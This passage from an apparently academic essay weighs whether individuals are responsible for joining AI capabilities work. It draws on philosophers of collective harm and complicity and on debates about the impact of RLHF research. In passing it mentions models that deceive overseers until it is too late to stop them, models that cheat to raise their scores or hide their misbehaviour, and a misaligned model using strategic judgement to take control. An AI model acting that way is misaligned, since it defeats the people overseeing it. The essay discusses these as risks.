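Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) went further in *It's Not My Fault*, surveying the principles that might require individuals to cut their greenhouse gas emissions and concluding that none was defensible. His central example is a Sunday drive in a petrol-hungry car, just for fun. Climate change will happen with or without the drive, and the drive alone could not cause it. According to College of Charleston course notes, also titled *It's Not My Fault*, he compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already flooding.

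He does not excuse every unnecessary contribution. Suppose five people are pushing a car off a cliff with someone inside, and three would be enough. A sixth person who joins in still harms the passenger, because that person intends the harm and is doing something unusual, unlike a Sunday driver, who intends no harm and is doing something ordinary.

Capabilities work falls between these cases. Few engineers intend a catastrophe, but training frontier models is much less ordinary than driving. The College of Charleston's notes also contain objections to treating either condition as necessary. A person who helped push the car for exercise, knowing what would happen to the passenger, would surely be responsible for the death. Slave owners harmed the people they enslaved even when owning slaves was common. Sinnott-Armstrong can answer that a slave owner's acts were enough to cause harm by themselves,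 so it doesn't matter how common they were. He can't say this about the person pushing for exercise, who resembles an engineer who knows the risks and takes the job because the work is interesting.

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks individuals should focus on getting governments to act. He considers it better to drive for pleasure while campaigning to make such drives illegal than to stay at home and do nothing else. Similarly, an engineer could keep their job and campaign for capability restraint. But one campaigner is about as unlikely to change the law as one driver is to change the climate. If a tiny chance of making a difference excuses the driver from staying at home, it should also excuse the campaigner from campaigning.

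The philosopher Julia Nefsky rejects the assumption, shared by most of these arguments, that an act can help only if it might make the difference. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, adapts another of Parfit's cases. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water, and ten thousand men in a desert are desperately thirsty. A cart will share out whatever water people pour into it, so each pint gives each man about one extra drop. Nefsky argues that adding a pint can make real progress towards relieving the men, even if none of them would feel any different for the extra drop. Voters often think like this. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a supporter of Hillary Clinton who sees her vote as progress towards victory but doesn't imagine that it will decide the election.

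An act can help in this way only while the outcome is open. If a machine was going to fill the cart anyway, pouring in a pint would do nothing for the men. It seems open whether companies will build dangerous systems before anyone understands them, since that depends on what many engineers, managers and governments do next. So even an engineer convinced by Budolfson could see resigning as a way to help.

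It is less clear why helping matters if things would have gone the same without it. James Fanciullo's *What is the point of helping?* argues that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that if we sometimes have a reason to act when we can't make a difference, it can't be the one Nefsky identifies. Even if Nefsky is right, her account shows only that a person has some reason to help. Someone deciding whether to give up a career needs to know how strong that reason is, and expected harm gives at least a rough answer.

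### Whether very small chances count

In the worked example, one departure lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in a million. Some people would treat a chance that small as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything less likely than one in 10,000. He reasoned that a healthy middle-aged man had roughly that chance of dying within a day and didn't worry about it.

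Parfit thought that a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, though he agreed that it may be irrational to think about the same chance of killing one person. A reactor has many components, and each might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically on any given day. If engineers ignored every chance of that size, there would be a disaster fairly soon. He concluded that small chances matter when they threaten very many people or when people take them very many times. Both conditions apply to AI. If all 5,000 engineers in the example ignored their one-in-a-million effects, they would together ignore about half a percentage point of risk.

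A cut-off also gives different answers depending on how people divide up their choices. Three years of work adds about one in a million to the risk, but a single working day adds about one in 700 million. An engineer who decided each morning whether to go to work could dismiss the risk every day for three years, yet add as much in total as someone who made one decision at the start.

A better reason to be wary of the one-in-a-million figure is that it comes from multiplying guesses. Nuclear engineers can test their components, and political scientists can study past elections. Parfit cites an estimate that one vote in a large marginal state has about a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding an American presidential election. But nobody has measured how much a month's delay would reduce the danger from AI, or shown that a delay would reduce it at all.

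Uncertainty about whether delay lowers or raises the risk can greatly reduce the expected benefit of leaving. Suppose an engineer is 51 per cent confident that a month's delay lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and 49 per cent confident that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected benefit of leaving falls from 8,600 lives to about 170. This is still more than the 54 lives lost through delay, but few people could claim to distinguish 51 per cent confidence from 49. An engineer in that position should spend more effort on finding out whether delay helps than on calculating how much they contribute.

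### How much a duty can demand

If small chances count, the duty may extend far beyond engineers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 million people subscribe to a chatbot and that losing them all would delay the project by a month. If a month is worth 8 million expected lives, each subscription would account for 0.16 of a life. That is a large harm compared with the benefit of having an essay checked. A threshold was supposed to excuse the student who uses a chatbot for this, but the student may not be excused if we judge by expected harm.

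Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, describes the same problem with emissions. Ms. Lavish travels constantly and drives an SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat and seldom drives or travels abroad, but she occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. One of Green's trips may cause the same emissions and give the same pleasure as one of Lavish's, in which case judging each trip by its expected harm and benefit means condemning both or neither. Nefsky thinks it implausible that Lavish does nothing wrong, and equally implausible that Green may never drive to the woods.

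Nefsky's solution is an imperfect obligation, a duty to keep one's contribution low enough over time rather than to avoid every act that contributes. Green satisfies this duty, but Lavish does not. In the case of AI, a student who sometimes uses a chatbot could satisfy it, as could a programmer who once fixed a bug in software that AI companies also use. Full-time capabilities work would be much harder to reconcile with the duty, because it is closer to Lavish's whole way of life than to a single drive.

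Nefsky also limits her objection, saying that it would not be implausible for morality to forbid driving for pleasure if each drive had a fairly high chance of doing substantial harm. In the example, one subscriber's chance of causing a catastrophe is about one in 50 billion, so Nefsky's objection easily applies. A capabilities engineer's chance is still small, but it is more than 50,000 times as large.

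Expected harm relative to the losses from abstaining is the most defensible of the four measures. A fixed limit on expected harm, such as one expected death, would let someone cause slightly less harm than that for a trivial gain, and would forbid them to cause slightly more even to avoid losing everything they had. Comparing the harm with the losses from abstaining avoids both results. It also fits the view of Nye (2024) that the strength of a reason to contribute to a collective effort should match the size of the expected benefits. The losses must include those to other people, such as patients who have to wait longer for a treatment.

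Suppose leaving would cost an engineer $900,000 over three years. American regulators are often willing to impose costs of about $10 million to prevent one expected death. By that standard, preventing 0.09 of a death would justify leaving. In the worked example, leaving prevents more than 8,500 deaths after subtracting the lives lost through delay. If the engineer's contribution were ten thousand times smaller, leaving would still prevent about 0.86 of a death.

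So if slowing AI down is as valuable as the example assumes, the threshold is very low, and almost everyone doing full-time capabilities work at a frontier company is above it. A junior engineer with an equally good offer elsewhere would have little excuse for staying. Someone in the same job who would lose a visa or be unable to support a family has a stronger excuse. But neither an engineer nor a laboratory director has a duty based on expected harm if they have looked hard at the evidence and can't tell whether delay makes a catastrophe less likely.

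## Reasons to refuse that do not depend on making a difference

If a frontier AI company is hiring exactly ten graduates and the eleventh on its list is as good as the tenth, expected harm gives the tenth no reason to refuse. Someone who believes the company is endangering everyone might still think it wrong to help. Some philosophers agree that a person can have good reason to refuse even when refusing changes nothing.

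### George and the weapons laboratory

In Williams's *Against Utilitarianism*, a chemist called George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the work with greater zeal.

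A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they do overall, would tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. The philosopher Bernard Williams argues in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), where the case appears, that this is the wrong answer. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams calls negative responsibility. On this view, George has to help make weapons because his rival is keen to, and could refuse if the rival were lazy.

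Williams thinks this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own acts. People build their lives around certain commitments, and opposition to chemical weapons may be one of George's. Williams calls it an attack on George's integrity to expect him to drop that commitment whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best outcome, because this cuts him off from his own convictions.

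Williams thinks consequences can sometimes outweigh integrity. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one, and the villagers beg him to accept. Williams thinks Jim probably should accept. He doesn't fully explain why the two cases differ, but suggests it may matter whether the people at risk are present or are hypothetical, in the future or somewhere else.

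An engineer who considers joining an AI company to keep a more reckless person out of the job is much more like George than Jim. The possible victims are mostly hypothetical, and one engineer's presence is unlikely to save nineteen people out of twenty. But Williams's argument mainly rebuts the claim that George must take the job. It doesn't show that taking it for his children's sake would be wrong. It also gives the more reckless candidate no reason to refuse, since that person has no commitment to betray. The argument doesn't support a threshold based on the size of a contribution, because a laboratory assistant may have as deep a conviction as the director. But people without such a conviction would have no duty to refuse, however much they contributed.

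### Taking part in what a group does

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz gave a reason that also applies to people without deep convictions. Under the Complicity Principle in his book *Complicity*, anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong or harm is accountable for what the other participants do. Each person is also accountable for what the group does together, "independently of the actual difference I make", as quoted in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*.

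Kutz bases this on a "participatory intention" to do one's part in something a group is doing. If one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for a picnic, neither purchase makes a picnic. But each friend shops so that they will have one, and afterwards each can say "we had a picnic". Kutz thinks people share in a group's wrongs in the same way. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* discusses his example of the airmen who bombed Dresden in the Second World War. Even if one airman's absence would have saved nobody, he would be morally defective if he therefore didn't care what had happened. He owes at least regret and some self-scrutiny.

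Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, argues that criminal law does not require an accomplice's act to have made a difference, only to be of a kind that could have helped. In an American case from 1894, a judge named Tally learned that his brothers-in-law meant to kill a man called Ross, and sent a telegram to stop an operator from delivering a warning. Nobody could show that the warning would have saved Ross, but the court held that it was enough if Tally's help had deprived Ross "of a single chance of life".

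Employees often say they did not intend to take part in what their company was doing. Kutz imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. He thinks constantly working with the company makes the engineer complicit, even if the engineer is sceptical of its aims. He also imagines Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university laboratory receives money from the American Defense Department. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, which will probably lead to weapons.

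Pauer-Studer objects that this relies too much on psychology. Some people are so good at rationalising that they feel no tension between their work and their picture of themselves. She would instead ask whether a person's description of their job is coherent, given the organisation's aims and rules. This seems better, because being good at deceiving yourself shouldn't excuse you.

On either version, complicity depends on taking part, however small the contribution. The tenth graduate would be as much a participant as the research director, but the student who pays for a chatbot probably wouldn't be one. Katz finds it hard to see a purchase as joining in a group's action, though he argues that a buyer may still contribute causally to a wrong without making a difference to it.

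### Complicity as a matter of degree

Kutz's principle determines whether people are involved, but a graduate deciding about a job also needs to know how much that involvement matters. Chiara Lepora, who worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a way to grade involvement in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). In a 2017 summary of the same title, they define complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that has, or could have, a causal effect. People who carry out the wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a co-principal and bears full responsibility.

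How much blame an accomplice deserves depends on four factors. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out their formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether people acted voluntarily and whether they knew, or could and should have known, that they were contributing to the act and that it was wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but has no responsibility for it, and therefore no blame. Badness refers to the wrong, not the wrongdoer's character, so an AI executive's good intentions would not by themselves reduce an employee's blame. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds to the blame, but Lepora and Goodin think knowingly contributing is enough for complicity.

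The contribution factor has several parts, and the most important is centrality. Lepora and Goodin list the ways a wrong might happen, weight each by its probability, and work out the proportion in which the person's act is necessary. Suppose an assassin's gun has a 5 per cent chance of jamming, and a second assassin who never misses stands ready in case it does. The second assassin's centrality is 0.05, even if the first gun works, because Lepora and Goodin judge contributions by what people could expect beforehand. A contribution also counts for more if it comes late in the chain of events, if nobody can reverse it, or if the person helped make the plan.

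On this account, it still matters whether a person could make a difference, even if they don't actually make one. The tenth graduate's centrality is very low, but it isn't zero if there is some chance that the company would fail to fill the post. Blame shrinks with the contribution, without a fixed threshold, and at some point it becomes too small to justify giving up a career.

Even when complicity counts against an act, other reasons can outweigh it. For example, aid workers may have to give supplies to a warlord to keep other people from starving. Lepora and Goodin think the workers may be right to do so, but should admit that they are contributing to a wrong.

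### A researcher, a recruiter and a cloud engineer

Suppose for now that it is wrong to train a model that nobody knows how to control. A pretraining researcher who designs the training run is taking part in the wrong itself, not just helping someone else commit it, because the design is part of the training. Lepora and Goodin would probably call this researcher a co-principal. They compare a scientist who helps plan a nuclear bomb with one who does technical work on it to someone else's specification, purely for pay. In their view, both are complicit, but in very different roles. A junior engineer who cleans training data to order is closer to the hired technician. For Kutz, both the engineer and the researcher are responsible for the finished model.

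A company's recruiter is further from the harm, because candidates decide for themselves whether to accept and can leave later. But a recruiter who persuades three exceptional researchers to leave medicine for AI may contribute more to the harm than any one of them. Saying "I only fill vacancies" would not excuse the recruiter, who fills them so that the company can train its models. A similar excuse failed for Miriam for the same reason.

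The cloud engineer's case depends on the job. Suppose the engineer keeps a network running for hospitals, shops and one frontier AI company. This is much like designing control modules that go into both household goods and land mines, so Kutz would probably hold the engineer accountable. That seems harsh, since a similar argument would apply to the people who supply the electricity. Lepora and Goodin's account is more believable, because it treats the engineer's contribution as small and remote and assigns correspondingly little blame. But an engineer who builds a chip cluster solely for training frontier models may be doing more central work than many researchers, because chips are so scarce.

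Shared purpose adds little to the blame in any of these cases. The three employees share their employers' aim of building or selling powerful AI, but nobody involved aims to cause a catastrophe. How much each person is to blame therefore depends mainly on what they contribute and know.

### What courts mean by a substantial effect

Someone who still wants a threshold might borrow one from criminal law. Kutz points out that almost anything one person does can assist another's crime, so the law must limit who is liable. IRMCT's *Specific direction*, part of a database of UN tribunal decisions, gives the standard for aiding and abetting that judges applied at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The help must have "a substantial effect on the perpetration of the crime", and the helper must know that it assists the crime.

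In practice this requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. Case Matrix Network explains that the tribunals needed to exclude remote involvement, and that in the Tadić case "direct and substantial" meant a contribution that in fact affects the crime. Appeal judges in the Blaškić case held that prosecutors need not show that the crime depended on the help. IRMCT's *Substantial effect* records that a trial court convicted Sredoje Lukić of aiding cruel treatment at a house because he had been present and armed. A defendant could therefore have a substantial effect even if someone else would readily have taken their place.

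Judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) disagreed about when supporting an organisation that does both lawful and criminal things counts as aiding its crimes. In 2013 they acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, of aiding crimes by the Bosnian Serb army. According to Opinio Juris' *Why the ICTY’s “Specifically Directed” Requirement Is Justified* (2013), general assistance to that army was not enough, because prosecutors had to prove that Perišić had directed help specifically to its criminal activities. A year later, in the Šainović case, the tribunal's appeal judges rejected that requirement. *‘Specific Direction’ and the Fragmentation of International Jurisprudence on Aiding and Abetting* argues that the Perišić judgement split the case law.

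Training a frontier model is not a crime, so these rules apply only by analogy. Under the Perišić judgement, a cloud engineer who runs a general network would not be complicit, but one who builds a training cluster might be. Under Šainović, knowledge and a substantial effect would be enough to make either engineer complicit. Neither rule would excuse people just because thousands of others contributed. But the tribunals gave no figure for what counts as substantial, and a judge might reasonably find that one junior engineer among 5,000 did not meet that test.

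Kutz wrote in 2007 that to convict someone of helping with a crime, British courts required only that the helper knew the act would tend to aid it, whereas most American courts required that the helper intended to aid it. An engineer who knows the dangers of AI but hopes they never materialise would not be liable under the American rule. But courts set these limits with prison sentences in mind, so people who would not be convicted may still have a moral reason to refuse.

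### Clean hands and self-indulgence

Critics often say that people who refuse in order to avoid doing wrong themselves care more about their own purity than about those at risk. If Jim let twenty villagers die because he couldn't bear to shoot one, the villagers' relatives could fairly make this complaint. Williams replies that critics who say this treat a person's reluctance as merely an unpleasant feeling. George is reluctant because he thinks the work is wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't help show whether he is right.

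The charge that refusing is self-indulgent is strongest when the refusal makes things worse for other people. If one graduate declines a job and another does identical work, the refusal hurts nobody except perhaps the graduate who declined and their family. So the charge is weakest when refusing would not change the expected harm from the work.

MacAskill makes a more careful case for taking harmful jobs in order to donate the salary. He starts with a surgeon who kills one patient to save five with the organs, which nearly everyone condemns. He argues that a harmful job, like Sophie's at the petrochemical company, is often different because nobody ends up worse off. If some people do, the harm may still be a side effect that the worker foresees but does not intend. He compares this to bombing a munitions factory to end a war sooner, knowing that some civilians will die. The benefit must then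 be much greater than the harm, so it would be wrong to kill 100 civilians to save 101.

A catastrophe caused by AI would threaten the same people whoever trained the model. An engineer with an equally able replacement could therefore truthfully say that their work made nobody worse off. Most engineers can't say this, because others would replace only part of their work. They would need to show that they did much more good than harm. Kutz thinks people can be complicit in a wrong without making anyone worse off, so even an engineer with a perfect replacement could be complicit.

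MacAskill's best example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis but saved 1,200 Jewish workers and deliberately kept production inefficient. This shows that complicity isn't always wrong. But few capabilities engineers could copy Schindler, because a company would soon fire someone who kept training bad models on purpose.

MacAskill grants that George has a strong reason to refuse, but thinks most graduates do not. Many have no deep commitment against the industry they might join, and others have one that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for an oil company, but if their deeper aim is to protect the climate, donating an oil salary might serve that aim better. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm, but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by doing this work than he would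 have by refusing it.

This is a good reply to people who are committed to an outcome, but it doesn't address commitments about one's own conduct. Someone who wants there to be fewer lies in the world may also be committed to not lying, and would not be making a mistake by refusing to tell one lie to prevent two. Similarly, an engineer may want AI to be safe and also be unwilling to personally expose strangers to danger. Engels's job served his commitment to an outcome and, as far as MacAskill tells us, didn't violate any commitment about his own conduct.

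### Where replaceability stops justifying a job

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* objects that an argument from replaceability could justify any job, even dropping a nuclear bomb, if someone equally capable was willing to do it. MacAskill does exclude careers he calls reprehensible, such as contract killing, but the essay argues that his practical reasons for doing so are too weak. In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggests a clearer distinction, based on whether the work violates people's rights directly. Contract killing does, so in his view it doesn't matter that others would do the same. He considers it reasonable to ask what difference one worker makes when the work causes harm only sometimes and indirectly.

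MacAskill's advice later became much more cautious. In 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, first published in 2017, he and Benjamin Todd argue that it is nearly always a mistake to take a job that does serious direct harm, even if it seems to do more good overall. Their examples of jobs that are probably too harmful include developing weapons, which was the job George was offered.

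Some of MacAskill and Todd's reasons to refuse a harmful job apply even when the worker is fully replaceable. The job may damage the worker's reputation and character, or encourage others to take similar jobs. People who expect great benefits from a harmful job have probably overestimated them, especially if they stand to gain from it. Only 24 per cent of the professional philosophers in one survey accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only results matter, and MacAskill and Todd think nobody should be certain enough of that view to ignore the others.

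They allow exceptions. They estimate that many ethicists would permit a serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times as large, though the multiple ranges from 10 to 1,000 depending on the moral theory. If the harm is only a side effect, a benefit two to five times as large might be enough. But they advise against taking a job if its benefits are less than 100 times the harm and the people it harms have not consented.

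In the earlier invented example, a capabilities researcher causes ten expected deaths even after allowing for replacement. 80,000 Hours estimated that donating $50,000 to a malaria charity saves about seven lives. To do two to five times as much good as harm, the researcher would have to donate between about $140,000 and $360,000, which some could manage within a few years. But the public has not consented to the risk, so the researcher would need to do 100 times as much good as harm, which would take about $7 million.

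This advice also applies only to *seriously* harmful work and accepts that every career does some harm. The researcher in the example does enough harm for the advice to apply, but the tenth graduate may not, unless we count the harm that the job does regardless of who holds it.

### Whether exposing people to a risk is a wrong

Arguments from complicity all assume that somebody is doing wrong, which is hard to establish in the case of AI. George's laboratory designs weapons to kill people, and the philosopher Cholbi, in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, counts developing deadlier microbes for warfare among the jobs that are wrong in themselves. An AI company, by contrast, sells a useful product and creates a risk that may never cause harm. If imposing that risk isn't wrong, the badness term in Lepora and Goodin's formula is zero, and so is the blame for contributing.

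One answer is that employees are complicit in the possible catastrophe, in proportion to how likely it is. But that is mostly the expected-harm argument again, which gave the tenth graduate no reason to refuse.

A better answer is that people can do wrong by exposing others to serious danger, even if nobody is harmed. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the other people on the road. As Kutz notes, the law punishes attempts and breaches of regulations that harm nobody. If training a frontier model is like drunk driving, the training is itself wrong, and employees take part in that wrong whether or not disaster follows.

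But sober drivers also endanger others without doing wrong, because they have a good enough reason to drive and follow rules that limit the danger. So the argument from complicity depends on whether the *company* has an adequate justification for the risk it imposes. The lack of public control over that risk suggests that the company may not have one. A company that could show it was preventing a greater danger from a more reckless rival would have a much better defence.

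Whether an engineer is complicit depends on whether the company is wronging people, not on whether someone else could do the job. An engineer who thinks the industry as a whole is behaving recklessly, but that a particular company is making the best of a bad situation, therefore has no reason based on complicity to refuse that company's offer.

Companies can also commit lesser wrongs, such as the careless testing behind the break-ins of 2026. Employees who worked on those tests may share some blame, which gives them a strong reason to insist on better safeguards and to leave if their employer refuses. It would not by itself justify everyone at the company resigning.

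People who can't tell whether a company is acting wrongly can still take the possibility seriously. The tenth graduate who has an equally good offer from a hospital should probably accept it, because they would lose little if the worry turned out to be mistaken. Someone in George's position, with poor health, small children and no other offer, would give up much more to avoid a wrong that may not exist.

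## Building applications, promoting models and doing safety research

The tenth graduate would be joining a company that trains frontier models, but most people whose work involves AI never join one. They build software on somebody else's model, recommend models to other people, invest in start-ups or try to make AI safer. Few of them intend to make AI systems more capable, but their work may do so anyway.

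### A designer and a reading tool

In early 2023, Matuschak had a growing number of ideas for software built on language models, including new interfaces for reading. He would not have felt comfortable doing capabilities work, but he had always thought of AI risk as someone else's problem. In his working notes, he describes realising that he could now increase that risk himself. He also saw that refusing to build on these models might mean more or less giving up his career, because they would soon be everywhere.

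An acquaintance told Matuschak not to worry: "you're just not that important!" AI was moving so fast, the acquaintance argued, that nobody would notice any acceleration he caused. Matuschak thinks this is basically right about his direct effect, but it leaves out what other people do after seeing his work. Young designers look up to him, and he has influenced people's careers before. Start-ups copy his prototypes, and he relies on them to turn his research into products, but he doesn't expect them to adopt his ethics. If those start-ups succeeded, they would also draw more investment into AI.

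These indirect effects can easily be larger than the direct one. Suppose his tool had 1,000 users, and five start-ups copied it and found 100,000 users each. More than 99 per cent of the resulting fees to the model's developer would come through the start-ups' products. He would not be responsible for all of that, since the start-ups might otherwise have built another AI product, but an estimate that counted only his own users would be far too low.

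Matuschak also considers what would happen if everyone followed a rule that permits any AI interface in an apparently low-risk field, such as reading, if the idea seems highly beneficial. He thinks people would probably lose jobs at an unprecedented rate. But a rule against all inventions that displace jobs would have forbidden the steam engine. A better rule would have to account for how fast the jobs disappear, whether the workers can move into new ones and what support they get in the meantime. Matuschak concludes that nobody could apply such a rule, because it requires predicting all of this.

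This test is closer to Parfit's idea that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm than to a measure of one person's effect, since other designers won't refuse because he does. Its result depends on how one describes the act. The frontier companies would have far more money for training if everyone built AI software, but it might make little difference to them if everyone built only reading tools.

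Matuschak decides to limit his AI work rather than give it up entirely. He commits to releasing only AI systems that he thinks are likely to have significant social benefit, and to avoiding work on any that could displace many jobs, serve directly as weapons or cause disastrous accidents. He accepts that this rules out self-driving cars for now, even though many people die in road accidents. He won't promote other people's systems uncritically, and he plans to present his own without hype, consult the public before releasing them and withdraw them if people object. Under these limits, he thinks the reading tool is acceptable for now.

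Most of these limits are on how far his work spreads, which makes sense if imitation is the main danger. But he also relies on others to copy and develop his designs, which conflicts with these limits. He has to judge for himself whether a project is beneficial enough, though he admits that he wants approval and fears falling behind.

In March 2023 he thought he might conclude that he was free to do whatever he liked with these models, but by the time he published the essay he had ruled out most uses. He called his commitments tentative and expected his views to change quickly. He was writing about GPT-4, which matters for anyone adopting the commitments now, because a product that lets today's agents act unsupervised could cause the kind of accident he wanted to avoid, even if its purpose is as harmless as reading.

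### How a safety method helped to sell AI

Matuschak doubts that safety research is a clean alternative, and cites reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an example. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defends his part in developing it. He first wrote about the idea in 2015. He expected simple versions to fail eventually, because some consequences are hard to evaluate and a deceptive model could behave well until it was too late to stop it. But his ideas for fixing these problems also required training on expensive human judgements, which most researchers considered impractical.

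Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 to show that the method could work. He considered starting with feedback generated by an algorithm, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use people. In 2019, a team under Geoffrey Irving finished the first project applying the method to language models. Colleagues later put the method into OpenAI's products, and the company used it to train ChatGPT, which an analyst estimated had 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

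Christiano guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days. Four days is about 120 times the 47 minutes in the earlier example of one engineer's departure.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI could have achieved much the same by training the model on examples of good conversations.

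Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, gave some support to Habryka's argument. Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, according to a guess quoted in the discussion, and it seemed much less commercially viable than ChatGPT. The comparison is weak evidence, because nobody in the discussion knew exactly how either company had trained its model.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would increase it by 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano guessed that a lasting increase of that size might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought this money would speed up AI three to five times as much as most other AI investment, which would make the acceleration roughly three to ten weeks.

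Whether the work was worthwhile also depends on how much it helped safety. In the earlier example, a month's delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. At that rate, research that speeds AI up by four days must lower the risk by about 0.013 points to make up for it. Research that speeds AI up by ten weeks must lower the risk by about 0.23 points, which is still only about a fortieth of a 10 per cent risk.

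Christiano argues that researchers needed to try the basic method before they could study how it fails or build better ones. His prediction was reasonable, and researchers can now study models that cheat to raise their scores. But nobody has shown how much safer this research has made AI. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, discussed below, and Christiano's critics at least agree that the benefits need to be weighed against the harms.

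Christiano also thought it increasingly likely that others would have developed the method anyway. One commenter objected that in that case his work did no good either. Christiano replied that when and how people do something matters, not just whether they do it. This is right, but it applies to the harm too. Having the method earlier gave safety researchers more time to study it and companies more time to profit from it.

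### Whether good intentions excuse side effects

In *Request* (2023), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, called pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social" and asked people who do so "directly and purposefully for its own sake" to stop, though not permanently. He explained in a comment that the request did not cover alignment researchers who sometimes advance capabilities as a regrettable side effect, even though he would make some of their trade-offs differently.

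A reader complained that nobody sees themselves as the villain, so everyone would claim this exemption. Soares had already conceded that some people would find a way to describe their capabilities work as alignment. But many others openly work on advancing capabilities, and he thought it was worth asking them to stop.

Good intentions don't make a method less useful to a company that wants to sell more powerful models, but they can affect which projects a researcher chooses and which results they publish. One way to check a researcher's intentions is to ask whether they would still do the project if it did nothing for capabilities. Christiano could plausibly say yes, because he wanted to build more ambitious alignment methods on top of RLHF. An engineer who improves how well a model follows instructions because customers want that would have to say no.

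Another commenter on Soares's post wanted researchers to measure side effects instead of trusting their own intentions. They could test each technique on both safety and general ability, and prefer those that improve only safety. This would catch a method that immediately raises a model's general ability, but not an insight that helps someone else design a better model two years later. The commenters disagreed about whether research into how models work internally has led to better models in this way. One said it had contributed practically nothing to capabilities. Others pointed to Hyena, a network design for handling longer texts, whose developers cited such research, though the citation doesn't prove they needed it.

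*I Would Have Solved Alignment*, posted on LessWrong in October 2023, complains that fear of speeding up AI was holding back people who should have been making it safer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, had kept most of its research private by default since 2018. The post quotes a later admission that the institute had been too cautious on too little evidence and should have shared more. Secrecy slows alignment research because researchers can't build on results they haven't seen.

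The post adds that the public listens to warnings about AI partly because leading AI researchers give them. If everyone who worried about the risk had avoided the field, governments would hear only from experts who saw no danger. People do take Hinton's warnings seriously because of his research. But this can't justify many careers in capabilities work, since a few eminent critics are enough to show that the worry is serious. The post also assumes that people who took the risk very seriously would build the first general AI with the "utmost caution", which is harder to believe after the break-ins of 2026.

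One reply proposed deciding case by case. If an idea would help build general AI and somebody else is bound to find it, a safety researcher can keep it private until others publish it, then return to the research that depends on it. This works best when the idea is useless for safety until AI is more advanced. If colleagues need it now, keeping it private slows them down too.

### Speeding up AI to make it safer

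Some researchers now propose deliberately advancing particular capabilities so that AI can do safety research. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* describes several such proposals and argues against them. Greenblatt and Stastny want models to become good enough to automate safety research before they reach more dangerous capabilities. Wei Dai suggests that a model with better strategic judgement might realise that improving itself was too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. Dai warns that a misaligned model could use the same judgement to take control.

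Safety and capabilities research draw on overlapping skills. Both alignment research and deciding which AI experiment to run next require good reasoning about questions that have no answer key. Researchers once found that models solved problems better when told to think step by step. The post argues that this technique, which looked like a harmless way to get more from an existing model, led to reasoning models, a breakthrough in capabilities. The post's opponents tend to think that safety-relevant skills are easy to improve, but that companies spending billions have already found all the easy improvements in general ability. The post points out that these can't both be true if the skills overlap.

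Speeding up AI also leaves less time for work that automation can't accelerate, such as negotiating a treaty. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if new generations of models arrive twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each one for safety work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that automation may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure, especially when models hide their misbehaviour.

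Even successful alignment can be dangerous if the wrong people benefit from it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling a model's behaviour in detail could help malicious users cause a catastrophe. It recommends that alignment papers routinely include a short assessment of this risk. *Position* (2026) warns that the same techniques could help censors, but opposes stopping alignment research because badly aligned models can also do great harm. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that advances in safety almost always bring powerful AI closer. Safety researchers therefore need to consider both who will use their methods and how much they speed up AI development.

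### Whether to prevent small accidents

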